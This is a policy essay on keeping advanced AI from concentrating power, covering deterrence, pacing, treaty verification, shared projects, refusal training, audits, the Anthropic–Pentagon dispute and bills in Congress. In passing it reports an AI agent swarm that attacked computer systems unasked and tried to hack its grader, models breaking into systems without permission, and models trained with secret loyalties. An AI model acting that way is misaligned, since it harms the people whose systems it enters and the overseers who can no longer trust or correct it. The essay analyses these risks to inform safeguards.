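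Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race for superintelligence creates these dangers whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. They note that the United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. Their point is fair, but a national power cut is much easier to notice than a training run.

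*Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that better chips and methods will make even successful deterrence temporary, presumably because a dangerous project would then need less hardware and be easier to hide. The delay would still leave more time for safety research.

Mazarr would rather have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and make those projects hard to destroy. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, in many small steps, so that no single moment would give one side total power. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also recommend resilience over winning the race or restricting it. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which works only if data centres remain vulnerable. Well-protected data centres make war less likely if Mazarr is right about gradual progress, but they protect a bid for world domination if he is wrong.

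The United States could also try to reassure its rivals that it would not abuse a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) concludes that such a promise would be hard to make credible to rivals who were sure that America would gain this advantage and that it wanted to use it against them. The promise might still calm rivals who were uncertain.

MAIM would at best divide power among governments that can threaten each other, including authoritarian ones. It could delay superintelligence, and with it the most complete form of dictatorship, but a ruler could still use any AI too weak to provoke sabotage against his own people. China would also have little reason to sabotage an American president's self-coup unless it expected the president to turn on China next.

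### Slowing down together

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, as well as Amodei and Sutskever. They warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, but they ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development.

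Two months later Amodei went further, citing the faster progress of AI and an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program that was grading it. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could have learned little about these dangers from the weaker models of the time, but he now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

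His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators employee-like access, so that others can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

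In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He also wrote that the United States should keep its export controls while it negotiates with China. Beijing would thus have to accept limits while the United States was still trying to keep it behind.

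The best-known complaint about Amodei's plan is that it would help China. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by publishing the models everyone else builds on, and that the plan threatens both. Under the plan, developers are supposed to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, which is impossible once people have downloaded it. Leavy notes that users downloaded Qwen, Alibaba's open model, three billion times in six months.

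If American companies were six months ahead and halved their pace, Chinese companies continuing at full speed would catch up in a year. But Chinese companies would probably slow down somewhat too, because they learn a good deal from American models. The size of that slowdown would depend on how much of their progress comes from copying, which outsiders can't measure well. The complaint about speed is therefore reasonable if only democracies slow down, but much weaker if China does too. Leavy's other route to victory would increase the danger from dictators, since any of them could download a superintelligence that an American company had published.

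Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed the plan. If a few company heads could agree on how fast everyone may advance, they could also hold back competitors who might otherwise limit their power. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that a closed group of states would struggle to verify compliance or to convince the countries it excluded that it was legitimate.

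Slowing AI progress could make a self-coup harder, though it doesn't determine who controls AI. A single American president would be less likely to have time to automate the army before leaving office, and legislators would have longer to decide whom military AI should obey. China's leader has no term limit, so delay alone would do less to restrain him.

### What a treaty would have to check

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and there is strong public support for building it. A treaty to enforce such a ban would need verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others are complying.

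Hendrycks and colleagues call a moratorium without verification toothless. The Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, failed to restrain the Soviet Union, which signed it in 1972 and then secretly expanded a germ weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people.

Inspectors could start with chips, because few factories make the best ones. They could record each chip as it left the factory and ask its owner to account for it later. They could also check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies. If a chip sends a secure reply to a computer within two milliseconds of a request, it must be less than 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Delaying the reply would only make the chip seem farther away.

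Tracking chips to verify an agreement works much better for new chips than for old ones. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China differ by enough to fill thirteen data centres with 100,000 H100s each. Inspectors would also need access to Huawei's manufacturers, which the Chinese government might refuse.

Large data centres are hard to hide. One with 100,000 H100 chips would draw about 140 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, and satellites can detect its buildings, power lines and heat. A site with 1,000 chips would need only 1.4 megawatts, about as much as 1,200 American homes, and could fit in an ordinary warehouse. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country might put data centres underground or divide training among many sites.

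Suppose a treaty banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. At the practical speed used earlier, 100,000 H100s could reach that limit in 29 days, while 1,000 would need almost eight years, so a site with only 1,000 would not matter much at first. But if better methods reduced the computing needed by two thirds every year, after three years the same 1,000 chips could train an equally capable model in three and a half months. The treaty would have to keep lowering its limit or restrict research into better methods. Compliance with a research restriction is very hard to check because a researcher can work out a new method on a whiteboard.

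Inspectors could check what known chips are doing by repeating random parts of a training calculation, using records saved by the developer, to see whether the results match. If an operator diverted 1% of its registered chips to a secret project, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Such checks would protect trade secrets only if both sides trusted the equipment used, and no government has yet tried them on a frontier data centre. They also would not cover unregistered chips.

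A cheater's potential gain depends on how fast a hidden project could move. Suppose it progressed at a tenth of the normal pace, and inspectors had a 30% chance of discovering it each year. It would need ten years to make one year of normal progress, and would have only about a 3% chance of staying hidden that long. If AI could do the research and cut the time to two years, the chance would rise to 49%. Verification is therefore most useful if a treaty takes effect before companies know how to fully automate AI research.

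Cheating on an agreement would probably be easier for a dictatorship. An American engineer who discovered a secret project could tell a journalist or a member of Congress, while a Chinese engineer would have to risk prison or escape abroad. Closed countries don't always keep their secrets, though. In 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz.

A ban that worked would do more against dictators than deterrence or pacing, because no ruler would have a superintelligence to control. It would not remove existing dictators or take away their cameras and chatbots. An exception for armies or intelligence agencies could also give the most dangerous systems to the people best placed to misuse them. The ban would need enforcing, and if that meant bombing a hidden data centre in a nuclear-armed country, governments would face the same problem as under MAIM, though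 with better evidence and a rule that both sides had accepted.

### One project for several countries

Governments could also build superintelligence together, so that no country had it alone. People who propose this often mention CERN, the European physics laboratory. Forethought has suggested that Intelsat is a better model for a technology with great commercial value. Intelsat was founded in 1964 by the United States and its partners as an international organisation to run communications satellites.

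| | CERN | Intelsat under its 1964 rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes | One for each member state | In proportion to investment, so an American company, Comsat, began with 61% |
| Vetoes | No single member can block an ordinary decision | Comsat could block any major decision, but needed partners with another 12.5% of the votes to pass one |
| Benefits | Scientists publish their results | Members shared the satellites and the revenue |

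CERN's member states have equal votes, so Germany, which pays about a fifth of the budget, has the same vote as Estonia. Members can tolerate this partly because particle accelerators aren't weapons. Neither the United States nor China is a member. A CERN for AI would also have to give up CERN's openness, because otherwise a dictator could copy its results.

Intelsat is closer to what Washington might accept. The United States has by far the most AI computing power, so votes based on contributions would favour it. The other members of Intelsat disliked the dominance of Comsat, the American member, and rules that took effect in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40%. The Soviet Union never accepted American leadership and set up a competing organisation, Intersputnik. China might respond the same way to an American-led AI project.

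Suppose a project gave the United States 45% of the votes, China 35% and everyone else 20%, and required a two-thirds majority. Washington and Beijing would each have a veto, because neither could reach two thirds without the other. Together they would have 80%, enough to overrule the other members. If an American president had escaped all domestic checks, two dictators could share control of the project. Caplan thought this kind of divided world could last.

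A member should be able to veto a new training run or a military use, but letting it veto the shutdown of a dangerous system would be reckless. One solution would be to require two thirds of the votes to proceed but let any one major member stop the project. A hostile member could then paralyse the project, which might be acceptable if everyone feared superintelligence more than delay. A similar dispute over vetoes arose in 1946, when the American plan for international control of atomic energy would have let no country veto its own punishment. That was one of the Soviet Union's main objections to the plan.

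Formal votes give members little control if the host country can seize the machines. Members could spread the data centres across several countries and divide the encryption keys, so that nobody could run the model alone. They would also have to make sure that no engineer had given the model a secret loyalty. A single project would leave no competitor with AI good enough to check it. The same weakness let the fictional Nathan Reeves take over Project Prometheus.

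Even a well-designed project would share control only among the delegates its members sent. A delegate from an authoritarian government would vote as its leader wished, so the project could prevent that leader from dominating foreigners without giving his subjects any more say. Members could forbid any government to use the system against its own people, but an authoritarian government would probably not join on those terms.

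### What governments have agreed so far

No government has agreed to limit superintelligence. The United States and China took a small step during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next meeting in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

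The White House announced the same arrangements but said the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence". China's English text uses "AI" throughout. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Even so, a phone call could prevent a government from mistaking a runaway AI for a foreign attack. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the dialogue to prepare for verification.

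Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes," he said (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

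Without an explanation, each government can decide for itself what counts as a major action and how much involvement is enough. Xi had made a narrower commitment with President Joe Biden in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House announced it in writing, but with no means of checking it.

Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes a proposal for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

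The day before Burnham's announcement, the government's AI Security Institute warned him in a letter that nobody knows how to make a model consistently do what its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both countries' support. The G20 also includes Russia and Saudi Arabia, whose governments would have little reason to accept a rule that limited their power at home.

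### Which humans would be in control?

Any dictator could sincerely promise to keep AI under human control, because he wants it to obey him. A system that obeyed only Xi Jinping would meet Burnham's standard that humans must always keep control of AI, and so would a robot army that obeyed only an American president.

The promise is meant to prevent loss of control, and it could help with that if governments kept it. It might also help against dictators, depending on how many people it kept involved. If soldiers had to approve each use of force, they could still refuse, as the South Korean commander did in 2024. If one general could launch ten thousand drones by pressing a button, a human would still be involved, but no other soldiers would be in a position to refuse.

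A useful agreement would therefore have to specify how many people must approve an action, who can stop it, and whether the ruler can dismiss them. Britain's proposed independent checks could help if the inspectors were independent of governments as well as companies. An inspector whom the president or party leader could fire might confirm that the AI was under control without asking whose orders it followed.

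## Keeping those who control AI accountable at home

Foreign governments would have little reason to rescue Americans from a president who had taken control of the country's AI, so most of their protection has to come from inside the country. But a measure that restrains one powerful person can easily strengthen another. For example, if the government can take over a company to stop its head from misusing AI, the president may end up controlling the AI instead.

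### One national project or several companies

A single national AI project would have no rivals able to check its work. The fictional Project Prometheus is an example, and some real proposals could lead to such a project.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved, calls for the "Manhattan Project-like program" mentioned earlier. The executive branch would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders, so that suppliers had to serve the programme before other customers. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, but that the commission had left this to the executive branch. The commission did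 not propose merging the companies, but a president who decided which company got the contracts and chips could gradually reduce several competitors to one.

Some people want AI companies to be publicly owned. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it. In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), one proposal would have OpenAI donate shares to a public fund. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic was not taking part. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, opposes government control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*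 (2026), arguing that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control.

A government with most of a company's voting shares could dismiss its head. But officials who answer to the president would probably cast those votes, so control would pass from the company's founder to the president. Non-voting shares would spread the profits without changing who controls the company.

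Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several. One project would end the race among American companies, but it would also end some healthy competition, in which companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible. Regulation could slow the companies down without merging them.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips might lengthen the U.S. lead and leave more time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might pool its own chips in response or blockade Taiwan. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause.

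A single project might or might not be safer from theft. If three companies each had an independent 10% chance of having a model stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 27%. One project with equally good security would face a 10% risk, but it would also be a more tempting target. If that nearly tripled its risk, the advantage would disappear.

Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. A president can work much more closely with one project than with five. Competition also gives companies a reason to sell their best models to the public, because a company that withholds them loses customers to its rivals. The government could order a single project to share its models, but it could later withdraw the order. Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, but considers the question very uncertain. Someone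 who thinks loss of control is by far the greater danger, and expects a single project to be more careful, could reasonably disagree.

Having several AI companies does more to restrain the head of one company than to restrain a president. A company head who plans a coup has to worry about rivals with similar AI, but a president can send the same order to every company or merge them in an emergency. The companies could still resist, and one might tell the public. If the government creates a single AI project, Forethought wants courts, congressional committees and ideally allied countries to oversee it. It also wants several organisations to sell access to the project's models.

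### Training AI to refuse

Developers can train AI to refuse to take part in a coup, as soldiers sometimes have. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic instructs the model not to help anyone seize illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power openly and through a fair process, and whether courts, elections or a free press can still check that power. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. Armies and intelligence agencies are among the customers most likely to want specialised models.

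OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. In the 2025 version, the company promises not to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's rules above its customers' instructions. This could stop a government department from overriding the rules, but OpenAI can rewrite them.

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors, proposes a different standard. It warns of "AI henchmen", systems that break the law for their bosses without the fear of prison that deters human accomplices. It argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse to violate central parts of the law, such as the constitution and criminal statutes, and that this is especially important for agents that exercise government power. Legislators can debate and amend the law in public, whereas a company can change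 its own rules in private. But AI that follows the law will also follow bad laws, and a leader can concentrate a great deal of power legally. Forethought notes that inserting a secret loyalty into a model may not be illegal, so a separate rule should forbid it.

Someone also has to decide what the rules mean in unforeseen cases. If the AI follows the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, those people may have had intentions that no other reader could see. If it follows the rulings it expects from a court or committee, the members could stage a coup themselves. Soldiers today would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed the right to run the country, but an AI trained to defer to judges might obey. If it relies on its own reading of the text, somebody may find a loophole. Forethought recommends testing models on as many awkward cases as possible, including absurd ones, before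 anyone relies on them.

A plotter can also divide a coup into innocent-looking tasks. One official might ask for a list of the army units near the capital, another for a legal opinion on emergency powers, and a third for a plan to keep the telephone network running. A model given only one of these requests has no reason to refuse. Companies would therefore have to keep records of requests and have people review them for suspicious patterns, which would let the reviewers see what government departments are doing.

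The simplest way to overcome a model's refusals is to retrain it. Engineers routinely adjust models for their research, and the same methods can remove a model's objections. A company could require several people to approve any version without safeguards. This would stop a rogue employee and perhaps an official, but a company head who could replace those people with AI would need no one's approval. Built-in refusals therefore restrain a model's users much better than they restrain its makers.

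Military AI needs extra safeguards because it may control weapons. Forethought suggests that small groups of robots take orders from different officers, as platoons do now, so that a general who wanted to command thousands of robots would have to persuade other people to pass on the order. Each robot should also have an off switch that works even if the AI's training has failed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants to ban all domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, by police as well as soldiers. A president might try to get round such a ban by claiming that protesters were foreign agents. The law would then protect the protesters only if the people or machines carrying out the order rejected that claim.

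Buying from several suppliers limits the damage from a secret loyalty. Suppose every supplier has a 5% chance of secretly controlling the robots it sells. An army that buys from one supplier has a 5% chance of losing control of all its robots. If it buys equally from three, there is a 14% chance that at least one supplier is disloyal, but only a 0.7% chance that two or more are. This works only if the suppliers are independent. If all three used the same AI model to write their software, one secret loyalty in that model could spread to every robot, and the risk of losing them all could return to 5%.

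### Auditors and evaluators

Audits are mainly a check on company heads, who have the best opportunity to insert a secret loyalty. In the experiments described earlier, auditors did much better when they could examine a model's inner workings and training data. Forethought would also show auditors the training code and its full change history, since a loyalty may be easier to find in the code than in the finished model.

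Once auditors have approved a model, the company can calculate a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from all its weights. Changing even one weight changes the code. If several people keep copies of the fingerprint, they can later check that nobody has tampered with the model. A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the model had no secret loyalties to begin with, so Forethought also wants different teams to handle different stages of training, and several people to review the code. A company could test these protections by asking a trusted group to try to insert a secret loyalty undetected.

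Under Amodei's plan for pacing, outside evaluators would work permanently inside each company and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. They could notice an executive using far more computing power than anyone could explain, which an auditor who visits once a year might miss. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

Karpf doubts that evaluators would stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so he expects that an evaluator earning a fifth as much for similar work would eventually apply for one. If evaluators earned the same salaries, investors in the company would probably be paying them. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to. Without that requirement,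 he expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. Amodei gives the evaluation organisation METR as an example, but Karpf cites a critic of METR who complains that Anthropic could withdraw its authority whenever Anthropic liked.

A law could stop companies from dismissing evaluators, but then the government would have people inside every frontier laboratory. If they reported only to the president's appointees, the president would know what each company could do and who was resisting. Forethought proposes sharing safety information with members of Congress from all major parties, as well as with the executive branch and independent experts. This would make it harder for a president to hide an unwelcome finding. The risk is that some members might leak secrets that foreign spies want.

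### People and machines that raise the alarm

Whistleblowers can expose a plot that auditors miss, if they are free to speak. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the policy after journalists reported it.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects certain employees of frontier AI companies who report catastrophic risks. It focuses on risks such as AI-assisted attacks with biological weapons and models that escape their developer's control. An engineer who discovered that the chief executive had a private version of the company's model might struggle to show that the law covered this. Legislators could fix this gap by adding secret loyalties and unauthorised access to the law's list of risks.

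The protection would still depend on employees knowing what is going on. A company head who used AI for the secret work would have fewer people who might report it. A president could also classify a project, so that an employee who told a newspaper about it might go to prison. Forethought recommends secure channels for such reports. For a classified project, the reports would have to go to a body the president could not control, such as a congressional committee with members from both parties.

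Forethought also suggests that AI systems alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. A widely used system would need to be very accurate. If it handled a billion conversations a day and wrongly reported one in a million, the recipients would get 1,000 false reports every day. Many people would also object to an assistant that could report them to the authorities. The idea is more practical inside armies and AI laboratories, which have fewer users and whose employees already expect to be monitored at work. A leader could order engineers to disable the alerts, but they would then know that he had something to hide.

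### Sharing access and limiting government use

Even a president whose AI refuses every illegal order could use it to outmanoeuvre opponents, for instance by finding loopholes in election law. Forethought proposes giving the opposition, journalists and civil society groups access to equally capable systems wherever this is safe. For models too dangerous to release, it proposes giving auditors and legislators the same access as the head of state.

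How widely an AI system should be shared depends on what it can do. AI that finds weaknesses in software should go first to the people who protect important networks, so they can fix the weaknesses before attackers learn of them. Several government bodies should oversee AI that designs weapons, but few people should be able to use it. Forethought thinks AI that advises on strategy should usually be public. It sees little danger in ordinary people having good advice, but a great deal in one politician having far better advice than the rest.

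Even with equal access to a model, a president's staff could run a million copies while the opposition could afford only a hundred. As a partial remedy for individuals, Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have a right to AI advice at least as capable as the AI the government is using against them. This would help the people described earlier whom a president might harass with thousands of lawful prosecutions. But they would still need judges willing to listen, and even an innocent person who wins can lose a lot of time and money.

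Amodei would also close a gap in American privacy law. Government agencies can buy information about people from private companies and analyse it in bulk. The gap existed before AI, but AI could combine millions of records about where people go and what they read to infer their political views. Congress could forbid such purchases, and courts could exclude evidence obtained from them. A secretive agency might keep buying data anyway, so legislators would need to inspect what it bought.

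Forethought proposes that AI used by the government should never serve a party or a politician's private interests. The principle is attractive but hard to apply, because an AI system that drafts a popular tax cut also helps the governing party. It would be easier to ban particular uses, such as searching tax records for damaging facts about opposition candidates, and to keep logs that the opposition could inspect.

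### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic's limits on government use of Claude led to an open conflict. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* reported that the Pentagon wanted these restrictions removed before it would agree to a $200 million contract.

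Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the events from a later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept a similar term. Amodei refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

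Part of the government's case is that elected officials and the laws they pass should set the limits on military AI, and that a contractor should not have a veto. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but not Amodei. Another company head might use the same kind of veto for purposes that Anthropic's supporters would hate. Elon Musk showed how much power a supplier can have in 2022, when he refused to extend his satellite internet service to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet.

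The Pentagon was also concerned that restrictions on AI models could cause military operations to fail. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this concern, writing of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly," according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

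The argument about elected officials is strongest where Congress has decided what the government may do. It is weaker for surveillance because the law lets agencies buy data that they could not otherwise collect without a warrant. A promise to use AI only lawfully would still permit a lot of monitoring that legislators never considered. The executive branch also decides first what is lawful, and a court may not correct it until years later. Refusing to sell a service is a smaller power than commanding an army, at least while the government can buy from somebody else. Congress could settle the matter by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, so that the country would not have to rely on Amodei's or Hegseth's judgement.

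Hegseth used two different laws to declare Anthropic a risk, so there are two main cases. Anthropic has so far won one and lost the other. In the August ruling in California, described earlier, Judge Rita Lin struck down one declaration and the wider bans on Anthropic's products. She found no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

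On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other declaration by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems and prohibit its use in defence work. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Katsas's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. This reasoning is a problem for anyone who hopes that AI will refuse unlawful orders, because a president could describe almost any built-in refusal as a security risk and buy a more obedient system.

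On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The company also warned that the government could punish other businesses for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

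Anthropic says the declarations cost it billions of dollars in business. It could afford to refuse and then sue, but a smaller company might have given in. The dispute shows that a company can resist a president for a while, at least when courts are independent and the government has no urgent need for its product.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruling, Amodei was at the White House signing an agreement with Trump. The other signatories came from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that the companies promised to set up:

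1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord mainly addresses accidents and misuse by outsiders. It mentions biological, chemical and cyber risks, and models that break into computer systems without permission, as had happened at several of the companies. An outside auditor checking a model's behaviour might come across a secret loyalty, and a strong board committee might stop a chief executive from concealing it. But some company heads can choose their own boards. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, controls a majority of its shareholder votes, for example.

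The accord doesn't restrain the president or give anyone the power to enforce it, though it leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Amodei called it only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

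Companies can also set stricter limits on themselves. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Transformer warned in January that selling shares to the public would weaken Anthropic's governance, and the company went public in November. Public shareholders may press for profit, but a stock market listing also brings disclosure rules and lawsuits that a private company can avoid.

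### Amodei's principles and the bills in Congress

In November Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds ever better AI), and pacing. Transformer had criticised him in January for seeking transparency first and binding rules later, even though he expected powerful AI within one or two years. It pointed out that almost three years had passed between ChatGPT's release and the passage of SB 53.

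He has since moved to binding rules.

The speed limits would do the most to limit concentrated power, because they could stop one company from using automated research to get far ahead of its rivals. Embedded evaluators could help too. The other principles mostly concern dangerous models, whoever controls them. Amodei's earlier proposal would let the government block a model for only four reasons: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make those dangers worse. A model safe in all four respects but secretly loyal to its maker might pass.

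Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what they would add:

| Proposal | What it would add | What it could do about concentrated power |
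| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Evaluations could show outsiders how far ahead a company was |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Could stop a product with a known secret loyalty, but might miss a model that a company kept for itself |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Evaluators might notice a plot, and the limits could prevent a sudden lead |

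The draft SAFE AI Act's liability rule would make developers pay when their models did something unintended. This would cover accidents but not a coup in which a model did what the plotter wanted. Most of the draft's other measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028, four months before the president's term ends.

### A regulator that answers to the president

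A regulator with the power to block models could itself become a tool for a leader who wanted to control AI. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary at any time, and so could have the regulator delay the models of a company that refused to help with surveillance and quickly approve those of a more obliging competitor. The regulator could cite safety for both decisions, and outsiders without access to the models would struggle to prove otherwise. The dispute with Anthropic makes this plausible. A regulator might also have more power over the company than the Pentagon, which could stop buying Claude, because it might be able to stop Anthropic from selling its next model to anyone.

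Amodei recognises the danger and asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Limiting the regulator to four risks would help, as would requiring an outside assessment before it could block a model. Congress could add deadlines, published reasons and a quick appeal to a court. It could also give the regulator's senior officials fixed terms, although the president might challenge those terms in court.

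Amodei also suggests letting private organisations evaluate models under government supervision. A president would find it harder to control several private evaluators than one agency. But the evaluators would depend on AI companies for business, so Karpf's worry about capture by the industry applies to them too. Congress could reduce both dangers by having evaluators paid from a common fund and assigned to companies at random, so that neither the president nor a company head could choose a friendly one.

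A hostile president could already use export controls, defence contracts and the Defense Production Act against AI companies, so leaving AI unregulated would not protect them. It would also leave company heads with fewer checks on their power. A narrow regulator whose decisions courts can review is probably safer than no regulator or one with broad discretion, as long as the president obeys the courts.

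Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. It still expects them to help, partly because some leaders would consider a coup only if it looked easy. Safeguards that impose little burden and have clear justifications are also harder to abolish without arousing suspicion. Politicians and company heads have the most reason to agree on safeguards now, while none of them can be sure who would win a contest for control.
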